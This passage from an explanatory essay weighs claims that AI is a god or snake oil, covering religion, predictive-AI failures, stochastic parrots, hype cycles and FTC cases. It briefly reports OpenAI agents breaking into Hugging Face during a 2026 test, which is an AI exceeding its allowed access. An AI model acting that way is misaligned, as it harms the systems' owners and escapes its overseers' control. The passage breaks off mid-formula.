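If AI were a substitute for God, it should weaken faith, and there is some evidence that it does. In an experiment in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, 1,400 people read about three advances, either in AI or in other sciences, with both groups reading about similar fields such as language and medicine. Religious conviction fell more among those who read about AI. The experiment tested for a temporary change after a short reading, so it is weak evidence about whether AI makes people lose their religion. The result is compatible with Zheng and colleagues, because religious people can use chatbots more than their neighbors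 do even if learning about AI makes them slightly less devout.

Better evidence links awe to ignorance of how AI works. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), by Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, combined data from several countries with six further studies and found that people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it. They were also more likely to find it magical, especially when it did things that seem to require human qualities, such as writing a poem, but they did not rate it as more capable or more ethical than better-informed people did. Because awe can make people more willing to use AI without raising their opinion of its abilities, there is reason not to read reverent language as a forecast.

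Most people don't picture AI as a god. *From Tools to Thieves* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 12,000 metaphors for AI, collected over a year from a nationally representative American sample and sorted into 20 common types. Many were ordinary, as the title suggests. The clearest change over the year was that people came to see AI as warmer and more human-like. They may trust a friendly assistant as readily as they would a god.

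### The Catholic objection

The Catholic Church considers it a moral error to treat a machine as a god, however well the machine works. In 2026, Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to AI. *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with the rights of workers and the power of their employers in the industrial age. The choice of date places AI in that tradition of concern about who holds power over whom.

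The Vatican had already addressed the charge of idolatry in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two of its departments issued in January 2025. The note calls it idolatry to put something humans made in the place of God. It adds that AI may be more seductive than the older idols mocked in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI does speak or at least seems to. It argues that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity through its own handiwork. Zheng and colleagues mention that Leo himself warned earlier in 2026 against relying on AI as an oracle.

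In the Bible, an idol is a false god, however well made. A Catholic can therefore agree that AI is powerful, and even that it will become far more so, and still say that calling it a god is false. This objection fits neither of the popular verdicts, that AI is a god or that it is snake oil. It concerns what people owe to a machine, so no benchmark result or forecast could settle it.

### Does resembling a religion make a forecast false?

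Many critics treat the superintelligence forecast's resemblance to earlier predictions of the end of the world or the arrival of paradise as a reason to disbelieve it. They argue, roughly, that people have made such predictions many times and have always been wrong, and that superintelligence is another version of the same story.

Religious language has accompanied both failed predictions and real technologies, so it doesn't show which claims to believe. William Miller, an American preacher, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843. His followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844, which passed without any visible event. In July 1945, General Thomas Farrell watched the first atomic explosion and wrote that people had dared to tamper with forces until then reserved to the Almighty. Physicists had already split atoms and run a chain reaction in a laboratory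 before that test, while Miller's only evidence was his arithmetic on an ancient text.

A little probability shows how much the resemblance could be worth. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, and then notices how religious the talk about it is. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that there is a 90% chance of hearing such talk if superintelligence is not coming and an 80% chance if it is. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

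0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18.

The forecast's probability drops from 20% to 18%. For it to drop to about 3%, religious talk would have to be nine times as likely when the forecast is false as when it is true. A ratio that high is hard to believe. If a mind far beyond ours were coming, people would surely compare it to a god, because they have few other comparisons.

The failure of every past prediction of human extinction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. This reasoning doesn't apply to predictions of paradise, which would have left plenty of witnesses if they had come true.

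Skeptics can fairly count a long run of failed forecasts against a new one if it was made in the same way. Miller's method has no track record worth having, and a forecaster who arrives at a date by similar reasoning deserves the same disbelief. A forecaster who extrapolates measured test results may also be wrong, but for different reasons, such as the trend changing or the test failing to measure what matters. The right comparison for that forecaster is with other people who have extrapolated trends in technology.

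Lindsay does not rely on resemblance alone. He puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, defining AGI as a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. His main reason comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks that judgment depends on values and commitments that only beings with something at stake can have. This argument would be just as strong if nobody had ever described AI in religious terms. Its weak point is the inference that a machine can't do something well because it doesn't care about it, since chess programs win without caring about winning. Lindsay would reply that war and politics are not like chess, because people have to decide what is worth winning. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could make such decisions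 well without caring about them, which makes "approximately zero" a very confident estimate.

He also argues that stories about AGI contradict themselves. His example is a book by Henry Kissinger and others in which AI both determines order and destabilizes everything. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so he thinks people can use such stories to prove whatever they like. But one technology can bring order in some places and chaos in others, and he quotes a sentence in which AI is a great risk "if unmanaged". Even a real contradiction would show only that some part of the book is wrong, not which part.

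A belief's resemblance to religion is more useful as a reason to look closely at how people hold it. Geraci's transhumanists hoped to escape death, and anybody with that hope has a reason to find early dates convincing. One sign of such wishful thinking would be predicted dates that fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in 2012 and did not find it. People who expect AI to kill them do not have that hope, though they may enjoy being among the few who know. Like a seller's interest in money, these motives matter only for claims that nobody else can check.

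How people treat a predicted date after it passes is more revealing. Some of Miller's followers decided that 22 October 1844 had been the right date, but that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could see it. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of that group. Sam Altman came close to doing the same in a June 2025 essay. In a passage that Lindsay quotes, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it was much less weird than it seemed it should be. If the takeoff can begin without anything looking very different, it is hard to see what observation would have shown that it had not begun. But Altman also wrote in that essay that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out novel insights, a prediction that could fail and that anyone can compare with what happened.

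Skeptics can protect their forecasts in the same way. If AGI has to beat people in *all* areas, any exception, however trivial, is enough to say that it hasn't arrived. Lindsay gives dates, which many skeptics don't, but in 2041 he could still defend his forecast by pointing to one thing that machines do badly. His and Altman's forecasts would be easier to test if both men named in advance the tasks that would change their minds.

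## Why is AI dismissed as snake oil, and where is the label right?

The label "snake oil" fits some AI products very well, particularly software that claims to predict what will happen to individual people. It is a poor description of language models, although companies exaggerate what those can do too.

The phrase "AI snake oil" owes much of its popularity to a talk that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, gave at MIT in November 2019. In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, he argued that much of what companies were selling as AI "does not and cannot work". His first example was software that supposedly judges job applicants by their body language and speech patterns in a 30-second video, ignoring what they say. He called it an "elaborate random number generator". According to TIME, people downloaded his slides tens of thousands of times.

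Narayanan suspected that AI snake oil sells because of real successes elsewhere. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, was a remarkable achievement, but it has nothing in common with a tool that scores job applicants. A buyer who hears both called AI may not realize this. Narayanan expected rapid progress on tasks like recognizing faces, because there is a right answer to learn from. He expected slower progress on grading essays or spotting hate speech, because people disagree about the answers. He thought that predicting crime or job performance was "fundamentally dubious".

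ChatGPT came out three years later. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor therefore mainly distinguished predictive AI, which forecasts things like reoffending or illness, from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They argue that predictive AI often cannot work, while generative AI works but sellers exaggerate what it can do. Murray explains in *How to spot real value in AI* that they also think some AI tools work exactly as claimed. Those tools can still do harm, and Narayanan worried about face recognition because it was becoming so accurate.

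Generation and prediction are different tasks, even when the same model does both. An employer who asks ChatGPT which applicants will still be doing well in three years is using a generative model for prediction, and the model has no special ability to foresee the future. Predictions are also harder to check than generated code. A programmer can run the code today, but nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so a useless hiring tool can stay on the market for years.

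### Can software predict how a life will turn out?

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. It used a study that had interviewed more than 4,200 American families six times over 15 years, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Researchers received about 13,000 pieces of information on each family, from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organizers scored 160 teams on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

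The score was R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who predicts the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. Narayanan found that most people expect a score between 0.5 and 0.8. Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues (2018) report in *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* that their predictions won for three of the six outcomes but were at most 20% better than guessing the average. A simple linear formula with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the winners. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds that no team beat the organizers' benchmark forecasts of whether a parent would take part in job training.

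One possible reason is that lives are inherently hard to predict six years ahead. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) raises this possibility and adds that machine learning works best when the future resembles the past. Another possibility is that the teams were predicting the wrong six outcomes, and other parts of life are more predictable.

In October 2026, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, a team that included one of the Challenge's organizers, tested that second idea in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. They also compared each chosen model with a formula that used a single variable, and the median improvement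 was 0.01.

A few things were much more predictable. The models scored 0.62 on a teenager's height and 0.53 on household income. But a formula using only the child's sex and height at age nine predicted teenage height about as well as the elaborate model.

These results are limited because Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half the families (2,121) and tested common methods rather than the newest ones. Large government registers might allow better predictions, but more data doesn't always help. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which data from a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than data from a large register, largely because the survey asked people whether they planned to have children.

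Narayanan found a similar pattern in criminal justice. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, used 137 pieces of information and was right 65% of the time. A formula using only age and number of previous offences was right 67% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. He concluded that AI is "not substantially better than manual scoring using just a few features" at predicting social outcomes, and he invited people to prove him wrong. The 2026 results support him, at least for survey data.

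That conclusion is weaker than saying the tools don't work. Narayanan notes that simple formulas often predict better than experienced professionals, because people judge the same case differently from one day to the next. A tool that only matches a simple formula might therefore still predict better than a judge or a recruiter. But there is little reason to buy a secret formula with 137 inputs when a points table predicts just as well and a defendant can check the arithmetic.

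### A predictive product that improved

Sepsis, an extreme response to infection, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. In 2018 the medical records company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually grade such models by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5. Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined outside tests covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range across hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

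Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

| Model | Tested by | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| Version 1 | Outside researchers, combined | 0.65 |
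| Version 1 | Wong and colleagues | 0.65–0.84 |
| Version 2 | Epic | 0.83–0.86 |
| Version 2 | Wong and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 |

This time the developer's figures held up. Wong and colleagues suggest that the first version did badly partly because it counted antibiotics as a warning sign. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, and so may learn nothing new from an alarm based on them. Each health system had tuned the second version on its own past patients, and these results don't show how well it would work without that tuning.

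Even a good score leaves many false alarms, because sepsis is rare. About 41 of every 1,000 visits analyzed at the University of Michigan involved sepsis. An alarm set to catch 60% of these caught about 25, but it also went off for 17% of the other 959 visits, or about 163. Only 25 of 188 alarms, about 13%, were correct. The best of the four systems reached 26%. The false alarms may be worthwhile if checking a patient takes a minute and early treatment saves lives, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether more patients survived.

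Epic's second model shows that predictive AI can sometimes work. It forecasts a process in the body that doctors can measure, and it does so hours ahead, which is a very different problem from predicting a nine-year-old's grades at 15.

### Is the whole industry a con?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject far more than predictive AI. Their 2025 book *The AI Con* opens by calling AI a con that companies sell to enrich particular people, as quoted in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). They argue that AI isn't intelligent, makes more mistakes than its sellers admit, and depends on thousands of remote workers whom customers never see. The complaints about profits and hidden labor could be right even if AI were extremely capable.

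Their view of the technology itself comes from Bender's work on "stochastic parrots", her name for language models. She introduced the phrase in a 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru and others. That paper was mostly about the risks of building ever larger models, and Bender (2026) lists environmental costs, biased data and text that misleads people among them. The argument about understanding has four steps:

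- A language model learns from the form of language, meaning the words alone, without what they refer to.
- Meaning connects words to the world and to what speakers intend, so it can't be learned from form alone.
- A model's text seems meaningful because readers imagine a mind behind it.
- When the text is correct, it is therefore correct by luck.

Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the second step with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded people. It learns to imitate their messages so well that it can take over one side of the conversation. But when a bear attacks one of them and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so its answer is useless. If the argument is right, language models will do well on familiar exchanges and fail at new problems. In a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's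 *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that correct output is "just by chance" and compared asking a language model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

Later results count most strongly against the claim about luck. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each step right would complete a 100-step proof about once in 38,000 attempts, so luck is not a plausible explanation for a result like this.

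Bender may mean only that nothing in a language model aims at truth and that its correct answers are a by-product of imitating text. In that sense, a model could be right 99% of the time and still be right "by chance". But then the claim doesn't imply that the model's answers are unreliable, and it gives customers no reason to avoid the product.

The premise that models learn from form alone has become less accurate since 2021, because developers now also reward models for code that runs and proofs that are valid, giving them feedback on whether their text was right. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* objects that the 2021 definition describes Markov chains, which choose each word from a table of how often words follow one another, and that language models are not Markov chains. That last claim is slightly wrong, because any program that picks the next word based on a fixed length of preceding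 text is technically a Markov chain, even if a very large one. The better objection is that a language model computes its choice instead of looking it up, so it can respond sensibly to a sentence nobody has written before.

Whether anyone can learn meaning from form is still unsettled. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the model's moves changed to match. Form can evidently carry a lot of information about the thing it describes. Whether this counts as meaning depends partly on definitions. Researchers also still argue about what language models can reveal about language, and Futrell and Mahowald (2026) respond to commentators from linguistics, neuroscience and other fields in *You Can’t Fight in Here! This is BBS!*.

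Bender's point about readers has held up best. She told El Español (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*, 2026) that companies encourage the illusion of a mind by having chatbots write "I" and show moving dots, as if somebody were typing. The "reasoning" that newer models write out before answering may create a similar illusion. Quanta Magazine reports that when Subbarao Kambhampati's lab replaced correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text, the model did just as well on a formal reasoning task. Another team found that between 30% and 60% of the written steps in some models had minimal effect on the answer. Kambhampati thinks the models do something closer to pattern matching than to reasoning, though he was impressed by the unit distance result.

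Bender maintains her view in a September 2026 essay with Gebru, translated into Turkish as *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* ("Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype"), which responds to the year's news about mathematics and hacking. They write that mathematicians who looked closely at OpenAI's results found them less novel than they first seemed, and that some accused the company of plagiarism. They also argue that AI companies favor mathematics and programming because people admire those fields and because checkable answers make models easier to tune.

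Plagiarism would be serious, but it is a charge against the company and has to be judged separately for each result. The point about checking is stronger, because success in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, is poor evidence that a model will give good legal or medical advice, where no program can. Still, tuning a model until it reliably solves hard problems makes it more capable, so anyone who explains the results this way accepts much of what people who make the parrot argument denied.

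Gebru and Bender cite security experts who blame the hacking incidents on OpenAI's failure to take basic precautions. ITWeb similarly recommends investigating excessive permissions and exposed credentials before talking of superintelligence. Both points are sensible, but careless security doesn't rule out capable software. Even if OpenAI left a weakness in its security, its agents still had to find it and work out what to do once they had access.

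In November, Bender told El Español that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story, that companies have built or will soon build all-powerful machines. She thinks the story exists to sell the machines. Lee Vinsel calls criticism that spreads a seller's claims in this way "criti-hype". Prospect quotes Bender's related complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with insiders trusted more than outside critics.

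### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world while remaining tools under human control. They present this comparison as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't call language models fake, and their argument doesn't depend on the models being weak. They treat inventing a method, building useful products from it and spreading those products through society as separate steps. A model can improve in months, while a hospital may need years to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulators. They expect the use of AI in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what is technically possible. They also think benchmarks measure progress in methods and reveal little about economic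 effects. A language model might pass every law exam and still change legal work slowly, since lawyers spend much of their time on things exams don't test.

Epic's sepsis models are an awkward example for them. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, three years after Epic released a better one, which is the kind of delay they expect. Yet hundreds of hospitals had adopted that first version before outside tests exposed its weaknesses, so institutions can also adopt bad products quickly. In their defense, the first version was a form of regression, a statistical method about a century old.

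In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Many readers had come to agree with them after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5. They found this strange, because a single product should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. The same reasoning would apply to a single spectacular proof. The rule is sound, but it obliges them to say what evidence would change their minds. According to a summary of the guide, they have also renamed their newsletter, moved away from debunking hype, and planned a book on the thesis for 2027.

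The thesis was still shaping the debate in 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question, while *AI is not normal technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if so, that doesn't show that the thesis is false. A more serious problem is that slow adoption limits only the effects that depend on customers. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a test, and the break-in didn't depend on any customer adopting them. If AI takes over much of the work of improving AI, that too could happen inside a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a separate argument that progress inside the laboratories will be gradual.

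### When is a false claim about AI illegal?

American regulators have punished some sellers of AI, mostly for specific and fairly crude claims. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced five cases called Operation AI Comply. Three involved schemes that promised customers an income from AI-powered online shops. Another was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

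Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a piece of text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. It told customers that the developers had used a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Independent testing on general text found an accuracy of 53%, barely better than chance. Students can lose marks and freelance writers can lose work when such a tool is wrong. Workado settled, and the FTC made its order final that August. The company had to notify customers about the settlement and must have reliable evidence before it makes claims about accuracy, but it did not have to pay a fine.

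The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings cases over "AI washing", its term for false claims about a firm's use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle such charges. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. He had raised more than $42 million for the app, which supposedly used AI to complete purchases. Prosecutors allege that it automated effectively none of them and that contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

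The law allows puffery, which is praise so vague or obviously inflated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, and sellers need no evidence for it. In 2000 an American appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. "The smartest AI ever made" would probably count as puffery too. "98% accurate" is a factual claim because accuracy can be measured, and the FTC expects a company to have evidence for it before advertising.

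Regulators can do something about AI products sold on false claims, but very little about exaggerated timelines. Alexandr Wang, for example, writes that superintelligence is arriving but gives no number that a regulator could test. A forecast can mislead investors if the speaker doesn't believe it or hides facts that undermine it, but a sincere forecast is usually lawful even if it turns out to be wildly wrong.

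Political priorities also affect enforcement. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, one of the original five companies, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing obstacles to AI. The order concerned a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews, so setting it aside did not make false accuracy claims legal.

### Which products deserve the name?

Snake oil is a fair name for software that judges job applicants by their body language, for Workado's detector as the company advertised it, and for any product that claims to predict a child's life years ahead with much accuracy. COMPAS is less clear-cut because it has some predictive power, though no more than two facts that any court already has. Epic's first sepsis model was weak and had inflated test results, while its second is useful but raises many false alarms.

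Language models are not snake oil, but the label can fit a product built on one. DoNotPay, for example, gave its customers software that could write legal documents but was no substitute for a lawyer.

The failures of predictive AI are also poor evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. If a nine-year-old's records don't contain enough information to predict her grades at 15, a far more intelligent machine using the same records would also predict them badly.

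## Why does opinion swing from one extreme to the other?

Commentary on AI has changed direction several times since 2022, usually without a matching change in the technology. AI systems do some hard things well and some easy things badly, so people who call AI a god and people who call it snake oil can both point to real examples. Opinion swings when people start paying attention to a different set of examples.

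### The swings since 2022

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. As Read tells it, hype dominated most of 2023, with claims that AI would wipe out the bottom third of workers in computer jobs within 24 months. A backlash followed when this didn't happen.
- August 2024: Shares in the Western companies leading the AI boom are down 10% from their July peak, and only 5.1% of American firms use AI to produce goods or services, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024).
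- Late 2024: Talk spreads of a "scaling wall", the idea that making models bigger no longer improves them much.
- March 2025: Read notices a "backlash to the A.I. backlash". Prominent columnists are telling readers to take AGI seriously, partly because new tools can write long research reports.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5, and many users who expected a leap are disappointed. Later that month a report that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail helps push down technology shares.
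- Summer and autumn 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, Altman says the singularity has come, and researchers warn of extinction.

Opinion swung mostly among columnists, social media users and investors. The wider public's view of what AI does better than people barely moved in Gallup's surveys. People were disappointed in 2024 and 2025 because they had expected more, not because the models got worse.

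### Does AI follow a hype cycle?

Many people in the technology industry explain such swings with the "hype cycle", a curve the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. A breakthrough raises expectations to a peak, disappointment sends them into a "trough of disillusionment", and they then recover slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, offered the curve to businesses as a way "to separate hype from reality" and decide when to adopt something new. Gartner says technologies often take three to five years to go through the cycle, "but some fall off along the way". In 2024 it placed generative AI just past the peak, as All About Industries reported.

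British railways fit the curve well. Investors poured money into them in the 19th century, the shares crashed, and the companies used the money already raised to build a national network. But The Economist, extending earlier work by the investor Michael Mullany, tested the pattern on Gartner's records and found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went through the whole cycle. Cloud computing became widespread without a bust. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, about six in ten never recovered.

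On these figures, a technology in the trough had about a 40% chance of recovering, so "AI is in the trough" was a poor reason to expect either a recovery or a collapse. Even that number is uncertain, because the data record where Gartner's analysts thought each technology stood. The test could also miss some successes if analysts stopped listing a technology once it became ordinary. *Worth Reading* (2020) lists Mullany's conclusions, including that nobody noticed some major technologies even while they were becoming mainstream.

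The curve also fits the recent history of AI badly. It has one peak and one trough, but commentators were gloomy in August 2024, excited the next spring, gloomy again by August 2025 and alarmed a year later. AI had earlier booms and busts too, with excitement in the 1960s and "winters" of low interest and funding in the 1970s and 1990s.

The research abstract *Modeling Hype* calls the evidence for hype cycles "mixed" and tries to explain how one could arise. In its computer model, people's expectations respond to how well a technology performs, but media attention amplifies them. In preliminary simulations, expectations overshot. This shows that media attention could cause such swings, but not that it caused the swings in opinion about AI.

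### Uneven abilities

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that its Claude model lost money running a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. These were different models, but someone who read only the first story would have formed a very different idea of AI from someone who read only the second.

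Bostrom's comparison in The Week helps explain the contrast. He likens current AI to a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because it can't keep learning as it works. This limitation matters less in solving an olympiad problem, which states everything the solver needs to know, than in running a shop, where the shopkeeper has to remember what the stock cost and which customer asked for a discount last week.

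Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and skepticism, argues in *The AI Conundrum* (2025) that people who have settled on a story about AI can easily find support for it. He thinks AI's uses in scientific research and medicine show that it is not all hype, but that other proposed applications may be mostly hype.

Sometimes both sides can cite the same puzzle as evidence. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers tested "reasoning" models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

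Critics of AI treated this as proof that language models can't reason. Lawsen and colleagues replied in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test didn't distinguish the ability to reason from the ability to write out a very long list. In preliminary tests, they asked several of the models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were right.

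The Apple researchers answered part of this objection in a revised version. They dropped the cases with more than 12 disks, where the answer might not fit within a model's length limit, and pointed out that the models went wrong long before reaching it. With eight disks, the first wrong move came after about 40 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) then repeated the test but let models solve the puzzle in stages. The models still failed at around eight disks, so output limits explained some of the failures but not all of them.

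A small error rate can look like a sudden collapse on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish the eight-disk puzzle about 8% of the time (0.99^255 ≈ 0.08) and the ten-disk puzzle about three times in 100,000. Such a solver can follow the rule but can't reliably apply it hundreds of times in a row. That is a serious defect in a machine meant to work unsupervised, but it is much narrower than an inability to reason.

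### The AI effect

People often stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, but far fewer people thought so after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander described how opinion swings on language models. Somebody releases an impressive system, and a critic, "usually Gary Marcus", finds simple tasks that it fails and says they need true intelligence. A bigger model later does those tasks, and the critic finds new ones. Casey Newton quotes this in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, a December 2024 essay in Platformer, and adds that Marcus had mocked GPT-2's arithmetic and GPT-3's everyday reasoning. By 2023, GPT-4 answered Marcus's test questions correctly.

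Marcus told Newton that companies train new models on the examples critics publish, so the models get those right but "miss slight variations". Anyone can check this by writing new variations, as the historian did with the Monty Hall problem.

Moving the standard can also be right. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess superbly while being unable to do anything else. Moving the standard becomes an evasion when the critic never says in advance what would count as success. Enthusiasts do something similar when they lower the standard. Marcus complains in The Week that none of the executives who announced the singularity had defined it.

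The AI effect can turn amazement into dismissal even when the technology hasn't failed. A user who was astonished by ChatGPT in 2022 soon took fluent conversation for granted, and by August 2025 was comparing GPT-5 with what people had promised rather than with what AI could do three years earlier.

### How "95% fail" got around

The 95% figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a preliminary July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. It made news in August, just as Altman was saying that investors were in a bubble. Shares in Nvidia and the software company Palantir fell, and MIT soon removed the report from public view, according to The Stack. In Fortune's view (2025), investors had treated the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, which wasn't quite what the research found.

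The meaning of the 95% figure varied within the report and changed further as others repeated it. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) gives it as the share of organizations that saw no return, but also quotes a statement that 5% of pilots were "extracting millions in value". Estrada (2025), in an early news story, wrote that about 5% of pilots achieved "rapid revenue acceleration". Elsewhere, the report gives 5% as the share of custom-built AI tools that reach production. A pilot that saved its company $200,000 would fail the "millions" standard but meet most of the others.

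Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) examines the chart in the MIT report that comes closest to supporting its headline claim of a 95% failure rate. In that chart, 20% of organizations piloted a specialized tool and 5% put one into production, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot reached production. BigDATAwire cites another of the report's findings, that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and internal ones 33%, which is hard to reconcile with a 95% failure rate of any kind.

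The evidence was also thin. Sanders, a business writer, counts 52 interviews, 150 survey responses collected at four conferences, and a review of 300 AI projects based on public announcements. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach, quoted by Futuriom, called on the group to release its full data or retract the report. Most pilots may still fail to make money, but the failure rate can't be determined from this report.

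Many people who shared the figure as proof that AI doesn't work seem to have overlooked that it came from Project NANDA, which develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report argues for buying a different kind of AI. Sukhareva, who found the method sound but seriously limited, points out that the report frames the problem in a way that supports NANDA's own proposed standard for agents.

"95% of AI pilots fail" made a much better headline than an accurate summary would have, and so did an earlier claim from MIT in AI's favor. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a graduate student in economics, released a paper about 1,018 scientists at a large American company. He reported that those who used an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The national press covered the paper, and two eminent MIT economists praised it. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said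 it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

The materials paper failed more completely than the NANDA report, since MIT disowned the paper's data. But both gave a precise number for something people badly wanted to know, and the MIT name probably discouraged readers from asking where the number came from.

### One trial, misread in both directions

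The third study favored by people dismissive of AI in 2025 was much better. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial for METR, the group that measures time horizons. They recruited 16 programmers, each of whom listed real jobs that needed doing on a large software project they knew well. On average, the programmers had worked on their projects for five years. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide, for each of 246 jobs, whether the programmer could use AI. Listing the jobs first mattered because AI users could otherwise have seemed more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

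The trial measured the change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

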